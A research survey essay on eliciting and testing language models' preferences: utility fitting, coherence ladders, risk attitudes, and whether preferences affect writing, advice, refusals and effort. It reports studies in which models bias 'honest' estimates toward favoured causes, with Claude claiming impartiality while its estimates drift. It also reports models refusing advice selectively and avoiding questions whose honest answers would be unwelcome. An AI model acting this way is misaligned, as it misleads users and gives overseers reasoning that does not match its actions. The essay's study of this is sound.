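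Buchanan and Foster correct for position using the scores that a model calculates for each letter before it picks one. At the usual setting, and ignoring any other replies, the probability of A is 1/(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the score for A minus the score for B. Suppose g is 3 when the kayak is option A and 1 when it is option B. If position adds the same amount to g each time, that amount must be 2, and the preference for the kayak must add 1 when the kayak is A and subtract 1 when it is B. The model usually answers A in both orders, but without the effect of position it would choose the kayak 73 per cent of the time. Averaging the frequencies from the two orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, can make a weak preference like this look closer to indifference than it is. The model chooses the kayak 95 per cent of the time in one order and 27 per cent in the other, so the average is only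 61 per cent.

A missing ranking could also look like indifference, and a small improvement to one option would help tell them apart, as with Nebraska and Wyoming. If GPT-4o still answered A in both orders at 2,500 and 3,500 dollars, it could not be indifferent at both amounts, but it might have a gap in its ranking or a weak preference hidden by the order of the options. The three amounts in the published example are too far apart to distinguish these possibilities.

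A researcher could add "indifferent" to the list of answers. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) uses both such a list and a forced choice, but the model answers for a user whose preferences the prompt describes. The list would still need a separate answer for "no ranking".

Rewording the question seems to matter less. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, replaced A and B with other labels, and inserted long passages of software code before them. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities remained highly correlated across these versions. But every version still forced a choice between the same two outcomes, so the tests couldn't detect the kind of change Lichtenstein and Slovic found in students, whose rankings changed when they had to name a price instead of choosing.

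### Improving an outcome step by step

The held-out pairs in these tests contain outcomes that also appeared in other pairs. A table of utilities for 500 outcomes can predict the choice in a new pairing of two of them, but it provides no utility for an outcome outside the table. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that coherent values should also extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

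They took outcomes from the 2025 study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each, varying one property at a time. A generator, for instance, might range from poor to excellent quality. They left out outcomes with no clear direction of improvement, such as jobs, and had human reviewers and GPT-5.5 check the rest. This left 100 ladders of seven versions each. They compared every version with 30 fixed outcomes, asking about each pair 20 times, ten in each order.

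For each pairing of a ladder with a fixed outcome, the share of choices going to the ladder's outcome should never fall from one rung to the next. Each pairing gives one curve, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. Ajayi and colleagues ran some models twice, once without reasoning and once with it, meaning that the model writes out its thinking before it answers.

| Model | Reasoning | Higher rung chosen over lower | Curves that never fall | Curves with a clear upward trend |
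|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | On | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | On | 98.5% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 98.4% | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Off | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| Average of all 16 versions | | 97.3% | 59.5% | 77.2% |

The models nearly always chose the higher rung when comparing two rungs directly, so their choices matched the researchers' view of what counts as an improvement. Yet about four in ten curves had at least one drop. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent the models are.

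Under their main measure, a curve fails if it dips even slightly, for example from 50 to 48 per cent. A curve has six steps, so if each step independently had an 8 per cent chance of going down, only 61 per cent of curves would never fall, which is close to the average they found. A small dip also need not mean that the model's preferences are circular, since it could be random variation or the result of a gap in the ranking.

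The measure also does not penalize models for ignoring improvements. A model that rejected a ladder's outcome at every rung would have a flat curve and pass. With reasoning on, Opus 4.6 had the largest share of curves that never fall but also the smallest share with a clear upward trend, so its top position may partly reflect how little the rungs affected its choices.

Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts choices from the rung, using 80 per cent of the pairs, and tested it on the rest. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder's outcome and one in which it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent after they shuffled the rungs. So improvements do affect choices in roughly the right way. I think the experiment is stronger evidence against precise utilities for each outcome than against a rough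 ranking.

Their results also conflict with the claim that coherence grows with a model's size, because GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. But this comparison comes from one family of models, and Ajayi and colleagues point out that developers often train smaller models on the output of larger ones. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered the score of GLM-4.5 Hybrid from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

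The share of curves that never fall also varied by topic. Without reasoning, it was 68 per cent for outcomes about life and species and 38 per cent for those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from. However, the first topic had only four ladders and the second only three, so the difference may come from the particular outcomes in those ladders.

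### Strength of preference

Exchange rates between lives depend on the sizes of utility differences, which are harder to establish than a ranking. Buchanan and Foster's tests of economic rationality, for example, found that models ranked portfolios largely consistently. They described each portfolio by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk, and had the model reply with a single letter and no reasoning. After correcting for the position of the options, all twelve models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk in every test. When two of a model's choices implied a third, eleven models made the implied choice at least 95 per cent of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 86 per cent of the time.

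The models did much worse when the menu included a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. Such an option should not affect the odds of choosing one of the original portfolios over the other. Buchanan and Foster's index for this test is 1 if the odds stay the same and approaches 0 as they change more. The scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 0.12 for Gemma 4. A model would score 0.12 if its odds went from about 15:1 to 1:1. The better portfolio may still be chosen more often after a large change in the odds, so a model can have a stable ranking while the apparent strength of its preferences depends on what else is on the menu. Thurstonian utilities are calculated from choice frequencies, so they have the same problem.

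Within this narrow setting, a simple formula fits well. Buchanan and Foster give a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent, the value

V = μ − β · (μ² + σ²)

where a positive β means aversion to risk. Every model had a positive β, from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 to 0.011 for Ministral 3. Take a risky portfolio with a return of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, and a safer one with a return of 5 and a standard deviation of 10. With β at 0.003, the risky portfolio is worth 7 and the safer one about 4.6. With β at 0.011, they are worth −1 and about 3.6. An investor who leaves the choice to a model could therefore end up with either portfolio, depending on which model she uses.

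Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow the formula with a chosen β, then estimated β from choices it had not seen in training. For targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, their estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. This is good evidence that their method can find a risk attitude of this form when a model has one. It also shows that developers can change the attitude with further training.

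Developers also use language models to estimate what a person wants, which raises a separate problem of consistency. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of someone's preferences and asked for numerical judgements about flights, apartments and hotels. The models were judging that person's preferences, not their own, so the results are not evidence about what the models prefer.

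One kind of question asked for the most the person would pay for an item. Another gave the prices of two items and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay up to 300 dollars for one flight and 380 for another, and the tickets cost 250 and 300. By these answers, the first flight is worth 50 dollars more than its price and the second 80 dollars more, so the model should answer that the second price would have to rise by 30 dollars. If it answers 60, no single set of dollar values fits all three answers.

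Ford and colleagues averaged repeated answers and found the dollar values that best fit the averages. Large discrepancies remained that more repetition would not remove, especially between the two kinds of question. This resembles the preference reversals between choices and prices. Their test assumes that each additional dollar lowers the value of an offer by the same amount. A person who would feel the loss of 300 dollars more than twice as much as the loss of 150 may not fit that assumption, so a model that judged her accurately could also fail the test. Even so, a travel program that combines both kinds of answer into one utility function can pick a different flight depending on which questions it asked.

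### Separating preferences from mistakes

An agent whose choices look inconsistent may have stable preferences but pursue them badly. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can learn this from behaviour only by assuming limits on the mistakes the agent can make. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) make such an assumption and estimate preferences and mistakes together.

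Language models played three games in which a player's own interest can conflict with the group's. Players decide how much to pay into a public fund in one game, face a shared risk in another, and draw on a common resource in the third. The utility function fitted to their choices covers the player's own payoff, the other player's payoff, the inequality between them, and the effect on the environment. The mistakes can include giving too little weight to later rounds, looking only one round ahead, choosing imprecisely between actions, repeating the previous action, and sometimes acting without regard to the consequences.

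Suppose paying 4 coins into a fund returns 6 coins to each player in the next round. A player that cares only about its own payoff gains 2 coins by contributing, but it will keep its coins if it considers only the current round. An analyst who assumed perfect planning would have to attribute this refusal to a dislike of helping the other player. Short-sightedness could also explain it, but the analyst would have to compare different rounds and games to find out which explanation is right.

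Abels and colleagues told the models to play characters with 24 different sets of priorities, and also gave them 15 established tests of social preferences. The test results did not consistently predict how the models played. Estimating both preferences and mistakes from the games predicted held-out choices better than assuming perfect planning, and estimates from one game helped predict play in the others. The estimated preferences broadly matched the instructions, with differences between models and games. This suggests that a model can carry a character's priorities from one game to another. The results are weaker evidence about the preferences a model has without such instructions.

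### Why the studies disagree

The same model could do well in one of these studies and badly in another. Suppose it ranks three flights for a traveller, always putting the third above the second and the second above the first. A utility function will predict all its choices. But suppose it also answers that the second flight is worth 20 dollars more than the first, the third 20 dollars more than the second, and the third 90 dollars more than the first. The ranking is transitive, but no dollar values for the three flights fit these answers, because the first two differences add up to 40 dollars, not 90.

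The studies also count different things as errors.

| | Variation the method allows for | What counts against the fit or the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Answers that vary with repetition or order | A held-out pair in which the outcome with lower utility wins more often |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Differences in how attractive the 30 fixed outcomes are | Any fall from one rung to the next |
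| Buchanan and Foster | In most tests, a constant pull towards one letter | A violation of a specific condition, such as odds that change when a worse option is added |
| Ford and colleagues | Answers that scatter around an average | Averages that no set of dollar values reproduces |
| Abels and colleagues | Short-sightedness, repetition and other listed mistakes | Choices that the preferences and mistakes together fail to predict |

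If a model always answers A when two outcomes are close, the three methods treat it differently. Mazeika and colleagues record a tie, which their utilities can fit easily. In Buchanan and Foster's test with identical portfolios, the same behaviour gets the lowest possible score. Ajayi and colleagues would record 50 per cent on every rung where the model did this, so a model that answered A every time would pass their test perfectly.

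A utility function also has more opportunities to fail when the situations are more varied. Buchanan and Foster varied only two numbers in a fixed question, and their formula accounted for 89 to 98 per cent of the variation in score differences in the models whose scores they could read. Mazeika and colleagues covered subjects from kayaks to asteroid impacts but always asked for the same kind of choice, whereas Abels and colleagues changed the task. Findings that a utility function fits choices between portfolios well but predicts play in a game poorly can therefore both be correct. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether the risk attitudes they measured would persist outside investment, or after a model had reasoned at length.

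## Whether elicited preferences guide what language models do

A ranking fitted to a language model's answers can predict its answers to more questions of the same kind. It's less clear whether the ranking affects what the model does when nobody is asking about its preferences. Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* by promising models that good writing would bring about outcomes they had ranked high or low.

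### A prize for good writing

Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and these utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. The models chose between outcomes that included political policies and lives saved among people of different religions, people of different countries, and different animal species. They almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer.

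Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's piece won. The two versions of the prompt differed only in this outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. In DeepSeek V3.2's ranking of countries, for example, saving 60 people in Kenya was at the top and saving one person in Russia was at the bottom.

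Three other language models judged each pair of pieces without seeing what the sponsor had promised. They read the pieces in both orders, could declare a tie, and decided by majority. The win rate is the share of untied pairs in which the version listed first in the table won.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6 |
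| Strong instruction to make an effort against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7 |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3 |

Across seven models and four tasks, effort instructions clearly improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, while a high-ranked outcome did so in none. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes were ties. So even if the true win rate excluding ties were 53.6 per cent, high-ranked outcomes would win only about three more comparisons per hundred than they lost.

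Effort instructions also lengthened essays by about 17 words and failure reports by about 66. Judges tended to favour longer pieces, so length may account for some of the 76.8 per cent. A high-ranked outcome changed the length of essays and failure reports by less than two words on average. It made grant abstracts about five words longer, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of features Zhou and Ackerman had compared.

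### What the controls exclude

If a model weighed up effort as expected utility theory describes, its gain from trying harder would be

(increase in the chance of winning) × (credence that the sponsor will pay) × (utility of the outcome, compared with no outcome)

Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning by 0.2, the high-ranked outcome is worth 10, and the low-ranked one is worth 2.

| Credence that the sponsor will pay | Cost of extra effort | Gain with high-ranked outcome | Gain with low-ranked outcome | When the model tries harder |
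|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 | Only for the high-ranked outcome |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | Never |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.4 | For both outcomes |

The two pieces would differ in quality only in the first case, so a model could have strong preferences about the outcomes and still produce the null result.

The controls are evidence against the last case, in which the model tries harder for both outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also compared high-ranked outcomes with a competition that offered no outcome, and found no reliable advantage, even when the prize was saving 1,000 lives. Effort instructions easily beat the ordinary prompt, so the models were not already writing as well as they could. High-ranked outcomes won only 48.6 per cent of comparisons with that same prompt.

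The difference in utility between the two outcomes could also have been too small to matter. Zhou and Ackerman divided the comparisons into ten groups by the size of this difference. The win rate was 49.6 per cent in the group with the smallest differences and 57.3 per cent, the highest of the ten, in the group with the largest. It did not rise steadily in between, and the overall trend was close to flat, but the result for the largest differences is a reason to repeat the experiment with only the most extreme outcomes. Letting the models reason before writing their essays did not produce an effect.

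None of these controls shows that the models believed the promise. The models wrote worse when the promised outcome was harmful, so they evidently took in what the prompt said about funding. But a model trained not to assist harmful causes might write worse after reading about one, even if it did not expect its essay to fund anything. In the online discussion *Do LLMs have desires*, one commenter pointed out that it is hard to tell a model realistically that lives depend on an essay. Someone replied, agreeing that it was difficult but warning that models act on cues about what the researchers want. An experimenter could make the promise more credible by offering something small and real, such as a ten-dollar donation, and including receipts from earlier rounds in the prompt.

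The outcome may also not affect how well a model writes. A courier may prefer one charity to another and still drive no faster on days when his employer gives the fee to the one he prefers, because he thinks every parcel deserves the same care. Similarly, a model trained to follow instructions may write to the standard the prompt asks for, whatever depends on the result. An effort instruction would then raise that standard but a promise would not, which fits the contrast between 76.8 and 51.2 per cent, so the controls do not exclude this explanation.

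Finally, the ranking may exist only as a pattern of answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman conclude something close to this, that these methods are not finding desires that motivate models the way similar preferences might motivate an animal. Their results fit this conclusion, but they would fit equally well if the models did not believe in the prize or did not care about it while writing. To choose between these explanations, we need to know whether models' preferences ever affect behaviour other than their answers to preference questions.

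### Advice, refusals and test scores

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, looked for such effects in five unnamed models. They asked each model which it preferred in every pair from a list of 72 possible donation recipients, and had it rank 36 of them directly. The ranking implied by the pairwise answers closely matched the direct one, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings.

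In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give money to. The models' recommendations correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user instead wanted to divide $100,000 among the 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

When a model's advice matches its stated preferences, a user who asks for advice may get the model's own ranking without knowing it. The match is weaker evidence that the preferences motivate anything, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions, and a model could answer both from the same learned associations. The models were also told that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to give their own opinion.

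Refusals are better evidence, because the researchers did not ask for them. After the researchers removed the wording that discouraged refusals, all five models refused to give donation advice more often for recipients they ranked lower (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). The reasons the models gave also varied with their preferences. Three models cited the user's right to make a personal decision in 96 to 99 per cent of refusals involving the highest-ranked quarter of recipients, but in 51 to 61 per cent of those involving the lowest-ranked quarter, where they appealed to neutrality more often.

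Preferences had much less effect on how well the models performed. Slama and colleagues gave them yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would help the user win a donation for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they ranked the recipient highly, one was less accurate, and two showed no significant relationship. In the model with the strongest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. On longer tasks that required web searches or breaking into practice computer systems, none of the models did significantly better for recipients it preferred. But those tests covered only ten recipients per model and could easily have missed a small effect.

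Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Training models to be helpful may suppress the influence of their preferences, which could return when a request is ambiguous or the training is weaker. Alternatively, the preferences may be shallow associations that produce consistent rankings but have little effect on behaviour. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, partly because they kept the models' reasoning to a minimum.

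### Estimates, random picks and persistence

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found larger effects in tasks where a preference could influence an answer that is hard to check. In one task, a user asks for an accurate estimate of, for example, the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentions a bet that will send money to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad cause if it is below, or the reverse. The threshold is the model's own median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed on the good side about 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58 per cent.

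In one case, the good cause would benefit only if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised this to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while writing several times that it would give its honest estimate.

These models may have been trying to please the user, who presumably favours good causes, though they were not trying to please a judge. When the estimate decided only whether the user or a friend would choose the charity, Claude models still favoured the user, but less strongly. The bias was also among the largest when the only consequence was that the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked. Some of the effect therefore probably comes from what the models expect the user to want.

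In another experiment, Betley and colleagues had models score 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100, then asked them in a new conversation to pick one of two activities completely at random for a group of friends. The correlation between GPT-5.5's scores and its picks was 0.82. It fell to 0.53 when the model could look up the time to a fraction of a second, and to 0.14 when it could flip a coin. Models with the clock often read the time before deciding which option an even number stood for. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting. The scores may partly reflect what models think is good for users, but for most of the biased models, the scores explained the picks better than separate ratings of users' welfare did.

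In a smaller experiment, Betley and colleagues measured effort by having models try to send bitcoin to a named recipient with a tool that always failed, and counting how many times they tried before giving up. The number of attempts correlated with how much a model said it would like a donation to that recipient, with coefficients of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are imprecise because there were fewer than twenty recipients.

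These experiments make it unlikely that models' preferences are only a pattern of answers to preference questions. They also suggest that a preference is more likely to have an effect when the model's task is to bring about the outcome directly. In the estimates and the random picks, the model's answer determined the outcome, and sending the money was the whole task. In Zhou and Ackerman's competition and the questions about short passages, the outcome depended on doing something else well. However, Zhou and Ackerman left out the most expensive recent models, so the contrast could partly reflect differences in the models tested.

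### Choosing a task and then doing it

Models have less reason to doubt a choice's consequence if it follows immediately. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then perform the one they chose.

In one experiment, language models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as putting 10 or 20 items in order. More capable models in particular chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, like sorting a list, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. The researchers compared tedious and creative tasks that required the same amount of writing, so a general preference for short answers does not explain the difference.

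In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly favoured questions that invited the kind of text they produced when told to write whatever they liked. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would probably be unwelcome, choosing them over otherwise similar questions only about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues argue that training does not easily explain many of these preferences, since it often rewards models for doing tedious work.

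They compare their design with paying people according to their answers. But the comparison holds only if a model cares which task it has to do, which is part of what the experiment is supposed to establish. A model could instead choose tasks by habit. The design does remove the need to believe in a sponsor.

Anthropic reports similar tests in the system cards it publishes about new models. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos describe how models' task choices depend on harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, urgency and agency. Developers train models to be helpful and harmless, so choices of helpful, harmless tasks may show only that the training worked. These choices could come from a desire to help or from a trained habit of avoiding certain requests.

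Tagliabue and Dung combined verbal and behavioural tests in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025). In one experiment, they told models only that they were AI agents reading letters. Claude Opus 4 sometimes stopped to reflect on what it had read, described this as good for its own learning, and passed up an option that would have made it more productive. Tagliabue and Dung reason that if the task had been only about collecting coins, all the models would have collected as many as they could in every condition. They acknowledge that their costs and rewards affected several things at once, so it is hard to tell what a model was giving up coins for. With so little instruction, Claude may also have been playing the kind of agent the task seemed to call for.

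Other studies compare what models say with what they choose in a described situation. Shen and colleagues (2025) compared models' stated values with their choices of action, and Gu and colleagues (2025) compared stated principles with choices in particular cases. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that both studies found substantial divergence. In an example that Wang and colleagues give from Gu's study, a model says whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then decides whether to divert a trolley that would otherwise hit five people. In one version, diverting it kills two people instead of one. A person could consistently accept the general principle and refuse to divert that trolley, because the principle covers only the sacrifice of one life. Wang and colleagues also object that the trolley was plainly hypothetical, so the study compared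 two kinds of answer that both lacked consequences.

Abels and colleagues found a gap between models' elicited preferences and their behavior in games where choices affected the players' payoffs. They used models' answers to established preference tests to predict the last round of each game. Players have no future rounds to consider at that point, so short-sightedness can't explain the prediction errors. The predictions were wrong most consistently about the player's own payoff, while errors about the other player's payoff and the environment varied by game and model.

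### Changing a preference inside the model

In these experiments, researchers changed what the model read and observed what it did. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation they found between preferences and behaviour doesn't establish that one causes the other. A model's recommendation of a well-known charity and its stated preference for that charity may both result from praise in its training text, without either depending on the other.

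Changing a model's internal activity would be a more direct test, like changing the planner's stored utility for delivery tomorrow and watching which routes it takes. The probes that Mazeika and colleagues trained only read this activity. A researcher could strengthen the activity that seems to represent high utility while the model reads about one charity, and see whether its stated preferences, donation advice and persistence all shift towards that charity. If only the stated preferences shifted, that would support the view that the ranking is a pattern of answers. The researcher would also have to make equally large changes in arbitrary directions for comparison, because any large disturbance might alter the model's choices. Slama and colleagues suggest experiments of this kind as future work.

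### What each view of preference implies

A strict behaviourist should be cautious about the fitted utilities from the start. Gul and Pesendorfer define preference by what someone would choose if given the opportunity, and a model that answers "A" has no opportunity to save 60 people in Kenya. The utilities summarise which letter the model gives when asked, and the writing experiment does not contradict that summary. Having the model choose a task and then do it comes closer to the evidence this definition requires. A behaviourist who follows Thoma could treat "naming this outcome when asked" and "working harder to bring it about" as separate options. The model's behaviour would then be consistent, but how it ranks outcomes when asked would not help us predict which ones it would work harder to bring about.

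Whether elicited preferences guide action matters more to functionalists, because they take a desire to be a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. A state that affected only answers to preference questions would hardly count as a desire. The null result is evidence against a desire that guides action only to the extent that the models believed the sponsor would pay. Biased estimates and greater persistence for favoured recipients are evidence for such a desire. A functionalist therefore has some reason to say that Claude Opus 4.8 wants money to go to good causes, but little reason so far to say that DeepSeek V3.2 wants to save Kenyans rather than Russians.

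Mentalists such as Hausman require the agent to have compared the options in the light of everything it considers relevant. A consistent ranking does not establish this, since we can't tell from a single-letter answer how the model arrived at it. Failing to write better for a preferred outcome does not refute it either, because an agent can judge one thing better and not act on that judgement, like the woman who stays in bed instead of going for her run. To rely on the reasoning that models write before they answer, a mentalist would need independent evidence that the written reasons produced the answer. In the giraffe task, Qwen3.6 wrote that it should aim for a number above the threshold to support the good cause, which looks like an evaluation that guides a choice. But Claude claimed in its written reasoning to be impartial while its estimates moved towards the good cause.
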